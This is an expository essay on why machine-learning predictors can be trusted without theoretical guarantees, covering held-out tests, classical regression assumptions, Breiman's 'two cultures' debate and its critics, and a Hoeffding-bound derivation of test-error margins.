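# Why machine learning can work without theoretical guarantees, and whether to trust it when we do not know why

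## Prediction from data and the kinds of guarantee

Machine learning derives rules for prediction from recorded examples instead of having people write the rules by hand. A program takes past cases with known outcomes, searches for a rule that fits them, and applies that rule to cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, traces the idea to the regression methods of Gauss and Legendre in the early 1800s. For most of the time since, statisticians worked with methods simple enough to analyse on paper. Theory has not kept up with many of today's most accurate methods, above all deep learning, which fits networks of simple units with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about theory but concede that no unified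 framework yet explains why or how these networks perform so well.

### A small example

A hospital wants to predict, on the day a patient goes home, whether they will return within 30 days. Doctors already have short checklists for this, such as the LACE index, which uses four measurements: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) and recent visits to the emergency department. These are the inputs, x. The outcome, y, is 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. A predictor, or learned model, is any fitted rule f that takes the inputs and outputs a prediction. A rule that adds up points and flags every patient above a cutoff is a predictor, and so is a neural network.

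Nobody predicts readmission very well. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports that the usual checklists have an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68 on patients from outside the original studies. AUC is the chance that a rule ranks a randomly chosen patient who returns above a randomly chosen one who does not, so flipping a coin would give 0.5.

To compare predictors, the hospital needs a loss, a number for how bad each kind of mistake is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. A useless rule can have a low error rate. In *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, 15.3% of the 267,491 discharges in one group of patients led to a return within 30 days. A predictor that always answers "no" would have been wrong only 15.3% of the time there,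 but it would have missed every return. If missing a return is four times as bad as making a needless follow-up call, the sensible rule is to flag anyone whose chance of returning exceeds 20%.

Now suppose the hospital fits a predictor to n = 5,000 past discharges. Its training error is the average loss over those records:

R_S[f] = (1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

Its true error is the average loss over the whole population of discharges from which the records came:

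R[f] = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

The hospital can compute the training error but cares about the true error. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) relate the two with an identity they call a tautology: R[f] = R_S[f] + (R[f] − R_S[f]). The term in brackets is the generalisation gap. The identity is trivial, but it separates the two things a good predictor needs, a low training error and a small gap. A small gap is not enough on its own, since the predictor that always answers "no" has almost no gap but is worthless.

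A predictor can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose it stores all 5,000 records by discharge number, returns the recorded outcome for any discharge on file, and answers "no" for the rest. Its training error is zero, but on new patients it is identical to the always-"no" rule. Real overfitting is a milder version of this. A flexible rule fits accidents of the sample along with the real pattern, so its training error understates its error on new patients. The problem still occurs in published medical work. *Predicting unplanned readmissions in neurological patients* used separate test data to compare its models, but computed several accuracy figures for the final model on the full set of patients, including those used to fit it, and warns that these figures are probably too favourable.

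### Testing on cases the fit never used

The usual remedy is the held-out test, which sets some records aside before fitting and measures the error on those. The whole field relies on it. Because the score comes from the held-out records, "anything goes on the training set," as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it.

When records are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The hospital splits its 5,000 records into ten parts, fits a predictor on nine, and tests it on the tenth. It repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the ten results. Efron ran this check on records of 812 very sick newborns at an African facility, using a small decision tree to predict which would die. The tree's error was 17% on its training data and 18% under ten-fold cross-validation, so it had hardly overfitted.

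The average is taken over ten fitted predictors, and the hospital may install none of them. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish how good a particular fitted model is from how good an algorithm is at learning from n cases. A held-out test measures the former, which is what a hospital needs to know before installing a particular predictor. A company that will refit its software at every hospital it sells to needs to know how good the algorithm is.

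Both procedures assume that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case, past or future, is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. Hardt and Recht give the example of a pollster who picks each voter at random from the full list of eligible voters. Hospital records are not collected this way. The 267,491 discharges above came from 138,099 patients, which means many patients appear more than once, and two stays by the same person are hardly independent. Hospitals also change over the years, so the distribution may change too.

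Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) calls independent sampling its only unverifiable assumption. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) counts the i.i.d. assumption among claims that cannot be tested even in principle. That seems slightly too strong, since finding the same patient more than once in a set of medical records is decent evidence against independence. But no number of old records can establish that next year's patients will come from the same source.

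### Four things called a guarantee

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, defined a guarantee in the KDnuggets article *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* as a mathematically certain statement about an algorithm's behaviour, performance or complexity. The term covers at least four different things, which rest on very different assumptions.

**A proof that a method is optimal.** Suppose the hospital knew exactly how common each combination of inputs is among patients who return and among those who do not. It could divide the first frequency by the second and flag every patient whose ratio exceeds a cutoff. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other rule catches more of the returning patients at the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the distribution is known, but the hospital does not know it. Hardt and Recht suggest trying to imagine a probability density over pictures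 of cats. Writing one down seems at least as hard as recognising a cat.

Classical statistics often assumes a family of distributions, such as the bell curve, and proves that a method is optimal within it. In an example from Efron, this optimality matters much less for prediction than for estimation. Given 25 draws from a bell curve, the median has an expected squared error 57% larger than the average's when both are used to estimate the centre. When they are used to predict the next draw, the median's error is only 2% larger, because most of the error now comes from the scatter of the new draw itself.

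**Some methods are proven to approach the best possible predictor as data grow.** Statisticians call this property consistency. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that some methods have it for every distribution. One such method predicts a new patient's outcome by a vote of the most similar past patients, with the number of voters growing more slowly than the number of records. The proof assumes almost nothing beyond i.i.d. data, but it doesn't establish how quickly the method improves. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) states that for any learning method and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method's error is no better than that rate at infinitely many sample sizes, even though some predictor could get the error as close to zero as one likes. A hospital with 5,000 records therefore cannot tell from consistency alone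 how close its method is to the best possible predictor.

**A generalisation bound** limits the error of a predictor fitted to finite data, and it does apply at 5,000 records. The analyst first fixes a class of candidate predictors, say every way of weighting the four LACE measurements and choosing a cutoff. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every predictor in the class then has a training error within ε of its true error. The bound has to cover every predictor because fitting selects whichever one has the lowest error on the sample, and a guarantee about one candidate named in advance would not cover the one selected. The margin ε shrinks as records accumulate and widens as the class becomes more flexible.

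A bound of this kind assumes i.i.d. data and a class of limited flexibility. It does not assume anything about the shape of the distribution, or that the class contains a good predictor. It limits the gap between training error and true error, but not the true error itself. If the four measurements carry little information about who comes back, the two errors will be close and both will be high. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) therefore distinguishes guarantees on the gap from guarantees on the error. No-free-lunch theorems rule out any advance guarantee of low error unless the method has an inductive bias that suits the problem. An inductive bias is a preference for some predictors over others that fit the data equally well.

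For large networks the classical bounds become vacuous, meaning that they are true but too loose to exclude anything. This does not imply that the networks should fail. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that these theorems cover the worst case over all distributions, and that a very flexible class may do well on the distributions that actually occur. Lipton had made a similar point, and added that a guarantee of coming close to the best candidate in a class is little use if the whole class is weak.

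**A confidence interval for a measured error.** This guarantee applies when a fixed predictor is tested on new cases. Each test case is like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, so the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. Langford's example is a rain forecaster who is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence the true error lies between 30% and 47%, and more test days would narrow the range. The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population of interest and that they played no part in fitting or choosing the predictor. It assumes nothing about the predictor itself, so it works even though Langford's forecaster says "no rain" every day. The interval can be computed only after the predictor has been built and tested, and Langford is explicit that his framework cannot settle beforehand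 whether learning is possible for a given problem.

So when people say that deep learning works without guarantees, they can only mean the first three kinds of guarantee, because the interval is available for any predictor, given suitable test cases.

### Three ways of not knowing why

"We do not know why it works" is just as ambiguous. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used the records of births and deaths in Breslau, now Wrocław, to estimate how likely a person of a given age was to die within the year, and from that he worked out how to price life annuities. Hardt and Recht conclude from this that "prediction requires no physics." Halley had no theory of ageing, but he knew how he had made his table, by smoothing and interpolating counts, and anyone could read off its predictions. He could not have explained why people would go on dying at the same rates. Users of a modern network face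 that question and two more.

One thing we may not know is why the learning method generalises. Networks with far more weights than training cases can fit those cases perfectly. This ought to mean overfitting, yet they often predict new cases well. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use the term "learning opacity" for the wider failure to understand how the weights evolve during training. Researchers can record every weight at every step, as Simon and colleagues stress, but so many weights interact that the process is hard to understand.

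The other is *what the fitted model computes*, which Stein and Raidl call "prediction opacity". Efron encountered it in data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. He fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to half the men, and it misclassified one of the other 51. He then deleted the 348 genes it had used and fitted a new forest, which made no errors. After he deleted the 364 genes that forest had used, the next one made a single error. All three forests predicted very accurately, but nobody could have named the genes that mattered.

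Halley's own question is why the world is regular enough to predict. David Hume asked it in the eighteenth century, pointing out that the sun's past risings do not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) restates the problem for image recognition. Suppose the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training picture of a cat or a dog. A network may have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it may have learned to do so when that pixel is red and to swap the answers otherwise. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, but they give opposite answers whenever the pixel is another color.

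Progress on one of these questions need not help with the others. A four-item checklist is transparent, and the theory of fitting it is well understood, but it too will fail if the patients change. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption a substantial assumption about the "uniformity of nature", and note that the puzzle over why networks generalise is not about this assumption. Even a complete solution to that puzzle could therefore leave Hume's problem unsolved.

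People disagree about how much this ignorance matters. Some hold that a good record on new cases is reason enough to rely on a predictor, whatever remains unexplained about it. Others reply that the record is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected, and that without a theory nobody can tell when those conditions no longer hold.

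## Assumptions and error bounds in classical statistics, and Breiman's case for judging by prediction

A classical statistician can offer more than a good record. They write down how they think the outcomes arise, and from that description they prove how far off their estimates are likely to be. The standard description is the linear model with normal errors. For case i, with inputs x_i1 to x_ip, it is

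y_i = β_0 + β_1 x_i1 + … + β_p x_ip + ε_i, where the ε_i are independent draws from N(0, σ²)

Suppose y_i is the number of days patient i spends in hospital and x_i1 is the patient's age. Then β_1 is the number of extra days associated with each extra year of age, among patients with the same values of the other inputs. The error ε_i stands for everything else that affects the stay. The model assumes these errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread σ for every patient.

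### What each assumption buys

The usual way to estimate the coefficients is least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the outcomes and the fitted line. With a single input, the estimated slope is

b_1 = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

where the bars denote averages. Putting the model's formula in place of y_i gives

b_1 = β_1 + Σ w_i ε_i, with w_i = (x_i − x̄) / Σ(x_j − x̄)²

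So the estimate is the true slope plus a weighted sum of the errors. If the true relation is a straight line and the errors average zero whatever the inputs, the weighted sum also averages zero. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. The errors don't need to have equal spread or follow a bell curve for this to hold.

If the errors are also uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the weighted sum is σ²/Σ(x_i − x̄)². The statistician estimates σ from the scatter around the fitted line, substitutes it into this formula, and takes the square root to get the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true one. Under the same conditions, the Gauss–Markov theorem proves that no other unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the outcomes has a smaller variance than least squares. Textbooks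 therefore call least squares the best linear unbiased estimator.

Only exact intervals require normally distributed errors. A weighted sum of normal errors is also normal, so the interval b_1 ± t·SE covers the true slope in exactly 95% of samples, however small the samples are. The multiplier t is 1.96 for large samples and somewhat more for small ones. Without normality, the interval still covers the true slope in about 95% of large samples, because sums of many independent errors are close to normal.

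The model also gives an interval for the outcome of a new case with input x_0. If s is the estimate of σ, the interval is

b_0 + b_1 x_0 ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x_0 − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

The point x_0 can lie outside the range of the data, and the inputs need not come from any particular distribution. If the model is true, the hospital can predict the stay of a patient older than anyone on file, with a slightly wider margin of error. No test on past patients could justify that prediction. Being able to extrapolate like this is the great attraction of having a theory, but it depends entirely on the theory being true.

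### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that the truth is y = x², with no noise at all, and that the recorded values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A statistician who does not know this fits a straight line. As the data accumulate, the slope tends to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/4 − 1/6)/(1/12) = 1. The intercept tends to 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The fitted line is therefore

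y = x − 1/6

The line fits the curve excellently by the usual standards. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for, is 0.94, and the typical error is 0.07 on outcomes that run from 0 to 1. The line would also fit well in a held-out test on further values between 0 and 1. The curve has no single slope to estimate, since it is flat at x = 0 and has a slope of 2 at x = 1, yet the usual 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.98 to 1.02 with 1,000 cases and is ten times narrower with 100,000.

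At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. With 1,000 cases, the prediction interval for a new case runs from 1.69 to 1.98. More data would not help, because the interval would settle at about 1.83 ± 0.15.

Suppose a second team studies the same law with values of x between 1 and 2. Its line tends to y = 3x − 13/6, with an R² of 0.99. Both teams worked carefully, and they report slopes of 1 and 3 with tiny standard errors. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove that the coefficients of the best-fitting line depend on where the inputs fall unless the true relation is linear. They suggest that this may explain some of the disagreements between published studies that use the same variables. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a misspecified model, for every kind of regression, as one whose best-fitting parameters depend on where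 the inputs fall.

The problem is hard to see when the inputs cover a narrow range. If x ran only from 0.9 to 1, R² would be 0.9998, but the line would still give only 2.90 at x = 2.

The standard error is wrong as well. The fitted slope varies from sample to sample even though the outcomes contain no noise, because each sample has different values of x. The usual formula treats the gaps between curve and line as random errors of equal spread, and in this example it understates the variation in the slope by about a fifth. Buja and colleagues recommend a formula from the econometrician Halbert White, known as the sandwich estimator, which does not require the model to be correct. On data about homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, it raised the standard error for one input, the percentage of industrial buildings, from 0.32 to 0.59. The ratio of that coefficient to its standard error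 fell from 2.8 to 1.5, below the level that researchers usually call significant. For median income, it lowered the standard error from 0.19 to 0.11.

White's formula corrects the interval for the slope, but the prediction at x = 2 is still 1.83. The formula also assumes that the cases are i.i.d. draws from one population. A statistician who uses it because they no longer believe the linear model therefore relies on much the same assumption as someone who tests a neural network on held-out data.

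### Conclusions about the model, or about nature

Anyone who plots the example above will see the curve at once. The standard defence of classical modelling is that good statisticians make such checks before they trust a model. Leo Breiman thought the checks were too weak to justify that trust. He had resigned from an academic post in probability, spent thirteen years as a consultant, and joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. There he found that every article in the leading theoretical journal began by assuming that a particular model had generated the data.

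Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a model of how nature turns inputs into outcomes, such as a linear model, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat that process as unknown and look for any rule that predicts well. He guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

Breiman starts from the truism that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well. In his example, a well-known statistician studied whether a university paid women less than men by regressing faculty salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had established that a linear model could have produced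 those salaries. The study might have been right, but the significance level could not show that it was, because it was calculated on the assumption that the model was true.

Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, objects that this sets an impossible standard. He argues that a model only has to describe regularity and variation well enough for some purpose, without necessarily making a claim about mechanism, and that a good statistician looks hard for ways it could fail before relying on it. His example is Mosteller and Wallace's study of twelve *Federalist* papers that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. They modelled how often each man used 165 selected words, estimating the rates from papers whose authorship historians agreed on. Then they checked whether a few odd words, errors in the data or correlations between words could have produced the result. The evidence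 for Madison was decisive for ten of the papers and strong for the other two.

Kass admits that few studies can be this thorough, which is close to Breiman's complaint. When the eminent statistician David Cox called Breiman's article partly a caricature of mainstream practice, Breiman answered that it depends on whom one counts. He guessed that people who run standard models from a software package outnumber careful modellers by at least 100 to 1.

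### Weak checks and many good models

To examine the checks themselves, Breiman simulated a regression with seven inputs and added nonlinearity in controlled amounts. Standard goodness-of-fit tests, which are supposed to detect a wrong model, did not reject the straight-line model until the nonlinearity was extreme. This is expected in theory, because a model with many inputs can be wrong in many ways, and a test that looks for all of them at once has little power to detect any one. Plots of the residuals (the differences between outcomes and fitted values) do no better. William Cleveland, a pioneer of the method, conceded at a seminar in 1993 that they could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. Adjusting a model until it passes makes the problem worse, because the tests are then no longer valid.

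This part of the case has held up well. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, cite later theory that supports it. Buja and colleagues, who defend regression, add that with many inputs, residuals tend to look as the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like.

If the checks are weak, many different models will pass them. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. Someone who wants the best five of 30 possible inputs for a linear regression has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many of them will usually fit within 1% of the best. Each set gives a different answer about which inputs matter. Breiman also found the effect in decision trees and neural networks. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get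 a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman used this against data modellers, because two of their models can pass every check and still describe nature differently. It is also a problem for his own case for judging models by prediction. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, observes that equally accurate models can process the same data in substantially different ways, which makes it hard to automate decisions with any one of them. If two models are equally accurate on today's patients for different reasons, their equal accuracy is no evidence that they will agree about a new kind of patient.

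### Accuracy against simplicity

Breiman then argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, drawing his main evidence from decision trees. A tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, so anyone can follow it. Breiman showed some Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials. One of its questions was whether the case came from a particular district, and he overheard one of the judges say he had known those people were dragging their feet.

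A random forest lacks this clarity. It fits perhaps 100 trees, each to a random resample of the cases, and considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each question. The trees' votes determine the prediction. Breiman compared the two methods on ten data sets.

| Data set | Single tree, test error (%) | Random forest, test error (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
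| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37% |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |

For the five smaller data sets, Breiman held out a random tenth of the cases for testing and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The five larger ones came with separate test sets. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

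The table shows convincingly that forests beat trees built with CART, but not that they beat every simple rule. CART, a program that Breiman and three colleagues had published in 1984, picks its questions one at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accuses Breiman of treating the model he had fitted as the best of its kind, the same mistake he found in others. Computers can now find small trees that are close to optimal, often within minutes.

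Rudin also uses the Rashomon effect to argue against Breiman. When outcomes are noisy, test performance suffers and analysts have to use simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models do about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, so if a great many models are nearly tied for best, some simple ones are probably among them. The argument depends on noise, so Rudin exempts problems in which the inputs determine the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, where complex networks dominate.

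Bruce Hoadley, one of the original commentators, had seen this in practice when he worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac, where lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a formula before anyone could use it. He built an additive scorecard, which gives points according to the range each characteristic falls in and adds them up. It had 162 weights, only one of them statistically significant, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the test sample. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin maintains that it is the norm for noisy tables of data. She reports that complex methods never improved on logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, in her own work on predicting manhole fires in New York. The engineers could also read the simpler model, and their comments helped her team correct the data.

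For tables of that kind, Rudin and Hoadley seem to have the stronger argument. A hospital predicting readmissions should at least try a well-built scorecard before accepting a random forest. For images and speech, the conflict Breiman described between accuracy and interpretability has been real.

### Accuracy first, understanding afterwards

Breiman still valued understanding. He thought the surest way to get it was to find the most accurate predictor first and then study how it behaves, since a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to nature.

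He illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. A rule that predicts survival for everyone is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression with all 19 inputs was wrong 17.4% of the time, and inputs 7 and 11 had the largest standardised coefficients. When he refitted it with only those two, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest had an error of 12.3%. To find out which inputs it depended on, he shuffled the values of one input at a time among the patients and counted the extra mistakes. Shuffling input 12 or 17 added the most, and a forest given either of them alone had an error of only 14.3%. The two are highly correlated, so either can replace the other, which helps explain why earlier analysts had selected different inputs.

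This is a good but small example, and the method does not always work as well. In the prostate data, Efron deleted every gene that a forest had used and lost almost no accuracy, so a list of important genes means rather little there.

A harder problem is that error bars on what a black box reveals can miss the true value far more often than they should. Bradic and Zhu simulated studies in which they knew the true average effect of a treatment, and estimated it with forests tuned by cross-validation. The method's 95% intervals should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With two background variables and 6,000 cases, they did so 94% of the time. With 20 variables, the figure was 57% at 1,000 cases and 33% at 6,000. In a different simulation with 200 variables, it fell from 18.5% to 0.1% as the sample grew, because the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong value, much as the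 slope of the line through x² does. Using a more flexible method does not prevent this error when the method was built to predict and the question is about an effect.

### Ozone and chlorine

Breiman's views came from his consulting, and he described two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the mid-1970s the agency wanted to warn Los Angeles about high ozone levels 12 hours ahead. His team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large linear regressions with squared terms and interactions to the first five years of data, and tested the result on the last two. The project failed because the final predictor raised too many false alarms.

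The other project was to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments that a compound breaks into. The agency had 30,000 compounds of known structure, which the team split at random into 25,000 for fitting and 5,000 for testing. Standard methods worked poorly on spectra of varying length, so Breiman built a decision tree from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions based on research into how chlorine shows up in a spectrum. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

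We cannot tell whether the tests explain the difference, because the projects differ in too many other ways and Breiman gave no random-split result for ozone. The tests could matter, since predicting later years is harder than predicting a random sample of the same years. Breiman blamed the primitive methods of the time and regretted that he could not try again with better ones.

The test supports the 95% figure for compounds like those in the database. Chemistry, rather than the test, gives good reason to expect the tree to keep working for some time, because the weights of chlorine atoms will not change. Some of that chemistry was also built into the tree's questions, so this success for the algorithmic culture owed a good deal to theory.

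Breiman wanted theory, but he wanted theorems about algorithms rather than about assumed mechanisms. He complained that nobody could explain why some of the best methods worked so well on finite samples, and he had headed a section of an earlier paper "My kingdom for some good theory." He praised Vladimir Vapnik's bounds on the error of a fitted classifier as a major advance. By his account, such theory assumes only that the data are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution.

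That list is much shorter than the linear model's, but it is not a subset of it. If the mix of patients changes, a true linear model remains true, but an error rate measured on i.i.d. cases may no longer hold. Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, distinguish a kind of reasoning they call "warranted", as in random sampling and randomised trials. The i.i.d. assumption is safest there because somebody has arranged for it to hold. Nobody did so for the Los Angeles weather or the agency's files.

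### Prediction under other conditions

Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical black box may be best when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, and he gave short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely examples. But people often want predictions "under quite different conditions from the data." He asked how the British epidemic of vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, and what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Neither question can be answered with a held-out sample of existing records. Cox wrote that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

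Breiman quoted this passage and answered, "I agree." When people must make a decision but have too little data to support predictions, he thought it reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He conceded more here than the tone of his article suggests. The dispute was therefore about how often people need predictions under new conditions, since both sides accepted that theory is useful for making them.

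Cox thought that having a theory was not enough to justify a prediction. He mentioned rational action theory in political science, which he said explains the past excellently but has failed to predict real politics. The line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 is also a theory of a sort, and it too fails as soon as conditions change. To justify a prediction at x = 2, a theory has to be right about what happens there, and a good fit between 0 and 1 is weak evidence that it is.

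The X-ray question is also difficult because it asks what would happen if somebody intervened. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, argues that no amount of passively collected data can answer such a question without an experiment or causal assumptions. Given those assumptions, he is content to leave the fitting to a black box, and he thinks time has proved Breiman right about that. Bradic and Zhu's simulations suggest more caution. Bradic and Zhu measured every variable that influenced both treatment and outcome, so the causal assumptions held by construction, but the intervals still failed.

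Kass makes the most general version of the complaint, which is that judging a model by cross-validation assumes the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data one cares about. He finds this assumption appropriate in many technological, business and policy settings, but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where researchers come to believe a result because it holds up across different experiments, instruments and even species. A single data set does not contain that variety, however it is divided.

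Even in business, the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones becomes less reliable over time. Hoadley warned that a test sample is usually a random sample of the current population, while the predictor has to work on a future one. His company redeveloped some of its core products every 18 to 24 months, limited the influence of any single characteristic, and forced scores to fall as certain measures of late payment rose. He also tested his own scorecard on samples from one, two and three years later, and it beat a more traditional card with fewer characteristics on all of them. Breiman agreed that conditions change, and replied that one should refit the model with data from the new context. That is sound advice once such data exist, but it doesn't help before then. Testing on a random split also can't show when the model needs refitting, as Efron found when he later divided his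 prostate patients by order of enrolment rather than at random.

### Fashions in method, and why prediction is forgiving

Efron, who also commented in 2001, worried instead that without theory to guide them, researchers who compare methods by experiment follow one fashion after another. He thought new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples without meaning to, or spend more effort tuning an exciting new method than a dull standard one. He also thought complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones.

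Breiman replied that he had been just as sceptical about neural networks until a 1992 conference, where he saw them outperform every method he knew on problem after problem. Yet his own article partly supports Efron's warning. In it, he reported that support vector machines had proved more accurate than neural networks and were beginning to replace them. Rudin points out that this ranking has since reversed completely for images and language. Breiman's general argument held up much better, and in 2020 Efron wrote that Breiman had been "more prescient than me."

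Efron suggests that methods with so little theory behind them can predict so well because prediction is easier than the tasks classical theory was built for. He imagines a study of healthy and sick people in which most genes are irrelevant and a few have a small effect. One can predict who is sick by pooling many weak clues without knowing which of them are real, but picking out the real ones is much harder. If the number of irrelevant genes grows a hundredfold, accurate prediction requires only about ten times as many active genes, while identifying them requires about a hundred times as many.

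His comparison of the average and the median, from the previous section, illustrates the same point. If each of the 25 draws has variance 1, the expected squared error in estimating the centre is 1/25, or 0.04, for the average and 1.57 times that, or 0.063, for the median. Predicting a new draw adds that draw's variance of 1 to both, so the totals are 1.04 and 1.063, a ratio of only 1.02. But adding 1 is correct only if the new draw comes from the same bell curve as the other 25.

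## What a held-out test proves about a model nobody understands

A held-out test depends on the same condition, that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If that and two other conditions hold, a short proof shows that the test gives a valid margin of error for any predictor, including one that nobody understands.

### Why the test works for any fixed predictor

Suppose the hospital has finished building its predictor f and has n discharges that played no part in building it. It runs f on each one and records the loss, L_i = loss(f(X_i), Y_i), which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (Any loss between 0 and 1 would do.)

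Since f no longer changes, L_i depends only on which discharge was drawn. If the discharges are draws from the population, each L_i has an expected value of R[f], by our definition of the true error. If the draws are independent, so are the losses. The test error is the average of these losses, so we only need to know how far an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value.

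The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an answer in 1963. For any positive number t, the chance that the average exceeds R[f] by ε or more is at most

E[exp(t Σ(L_i − R[f]))] / exp(tnε)

Because the losses are independent, the expectation on top is a product of n separate expectations, one per case. Hoeffding showed that each of them is at most exp(t²/8) when the losses lie between 0 and 1. So the chance is at most exp(nt²/8 − tnε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same limit applies to straying below, so

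P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is the square root of ln(2/0.05)/20,000, which is 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. If the predictor gets 12% of the test cases wrong, the hospital can put the predictor's true error rate between 10.6% and 13.4%, using a procedure that fails at most one time in twenty. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases. For simple error rates, the binomial calculation that Langford used for his rain forecaster is tighter, and gives a margin of about 1 point at worst with 10,000 cases.

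The margin in the formula depends only on δ and n, so it is the same for a four-item checklist and a network with a billion weights if both take the same test.

The proof's conditions all concern the test cases. They must be independent, so that the proof can write the expectation as a product. Suppose 5,000 test discharges come from 2,500 patients with two stays each, and the predictor is always right on both of a patient's stays or wrong on both. The hospital then has only 2,500 independent losses, and its margin is 2.7 points instead of 1.9. The cases must also come from the population of interest, because otherwise the losses average to the error on some other population. And nobody may use the test cases to build or choose f, because f would then depend on which cases came up, and its losses on them would no longer average to R[f].

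The result is also only an average. If 100 of the 10,000 test patients are over 90, the margin for that group is 13.6 points, so a predictor could do very badly on them without the test showing it clearly.

### What cross-validation estimates

Small studies usually rely on cross-validation, but Hoeffding's argument does not apply to it, because ten-fold cross-validation uses each record to fit nine of the ten predictors and to test the other one.

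Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, asked whether cross-validation estimates the error of the model in hand or the method's average error over samples of that size, the two quantities Luo and Barber distinguish. They proved that for least squares, when the linear model with normal errors is true, cross-validation estimates the average error better than the error of the model in hand.

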